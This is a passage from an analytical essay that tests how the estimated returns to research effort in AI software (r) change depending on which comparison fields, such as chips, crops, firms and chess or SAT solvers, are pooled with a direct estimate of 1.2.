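The choice of other fields to include matters more when the direct estimate from software data is less certain. If that estimate's standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.5, the chance that r is above 1 would be 51 percent with chips included and 23 percent without them.

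### Which fields belong in the comparison

The table repeats the calculation with other choices that one could defend. The direct estimate is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 throughout.

| Comparison fields | Their median r | Their weight | Combined median | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1.20 | 64% |
| Chips, firms, US economy, crops | 0.74 | 11% | 1.14 | 61% |
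| The same, with chips measured by transistor width | 0.62 | 16% | 1.08 | 57% |
| The same four, with wheat, soybeans and corn counted separately | 0.41 | 11% | 1.07 | 56% |
| Firms, US economy, crops | 0.39 | 26% | 0.89 | 40% |
| Chess, SAT solvers, linear programming | 1.5 | 30% | 1.28 | 72% |

Several of these differences come from how fields are measured and counted, and have nothing to do with AI. Measuring chips by transistor width instead of density lowers the chance by 4 percentage points. Counting three crops as three fields lowers it by 5 points, although the crops share breeding methods and often the same companies. The American economy includes the chip industry, the farms and the listed firms, so it is not an independent fourth observation.

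The case for leaving out chips is that they are an outlier, studied so often because their progress lasted unusually long. Including a technology because it succeeded will overstate typical returns. But AI software has also improved unusually fast, so a typical technology may be the wrong comparison. A more basic problem is that the low values are in the wrong unit. Averaging 0.2 for crops with 1.2 for software treats a doubling of corn yields as if it were a doubling of research effort. Dropping chips and keeping crops therefore removes the one field in the original list whose output is measured in something close to the right unit.

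Chess, SAT solvers and linear programming are better comparisons, because progress in them means getting the same result with less computation. That row omits image recognition because the direct estimate already starts from it. But the three values come from a single study, so they may share its errors, and two of them are based on one observation each. They also lack the adjustments that Davidson and Houlden made to the image recognition value, which multiply r by about 0.86 in total. Applying the same factor here lowers the chance from 72 to 68 percent.

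The direct estimate of 1.2 also already includes a cut, made partly on the grounds that returns in most fields diminish more steeply than in software, so combining it with crops and the American economy counts some of the same evidence twice. If we start from 1.7, the value before the cut, the chance that r is above 1 is 83 percent with the original four fields and 63 percent without chips. The cut also accounts for software moving closer to its ceiling, so 1.7 may be too high for the early 2030s, but the lower figures in the table are probably too pessimistic because of the double counting.

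A reasonable choice would give most of the weight to direct estimates, some to other kinds of software, and a little to chips measured by the cost of computing. Crops and the wider economy would get no numerical weight, though they are still a reason to expect that returns can become much steeper than they are now. Chips should get much more weight in a model that includes chip research, because an r of 5 is a direct measurement there. Giving chips half the weight among the original four fields would raise the chance for software from 61 percent to only about 66 percent, so relying heavily on the comparison with chips changes the forecast little.
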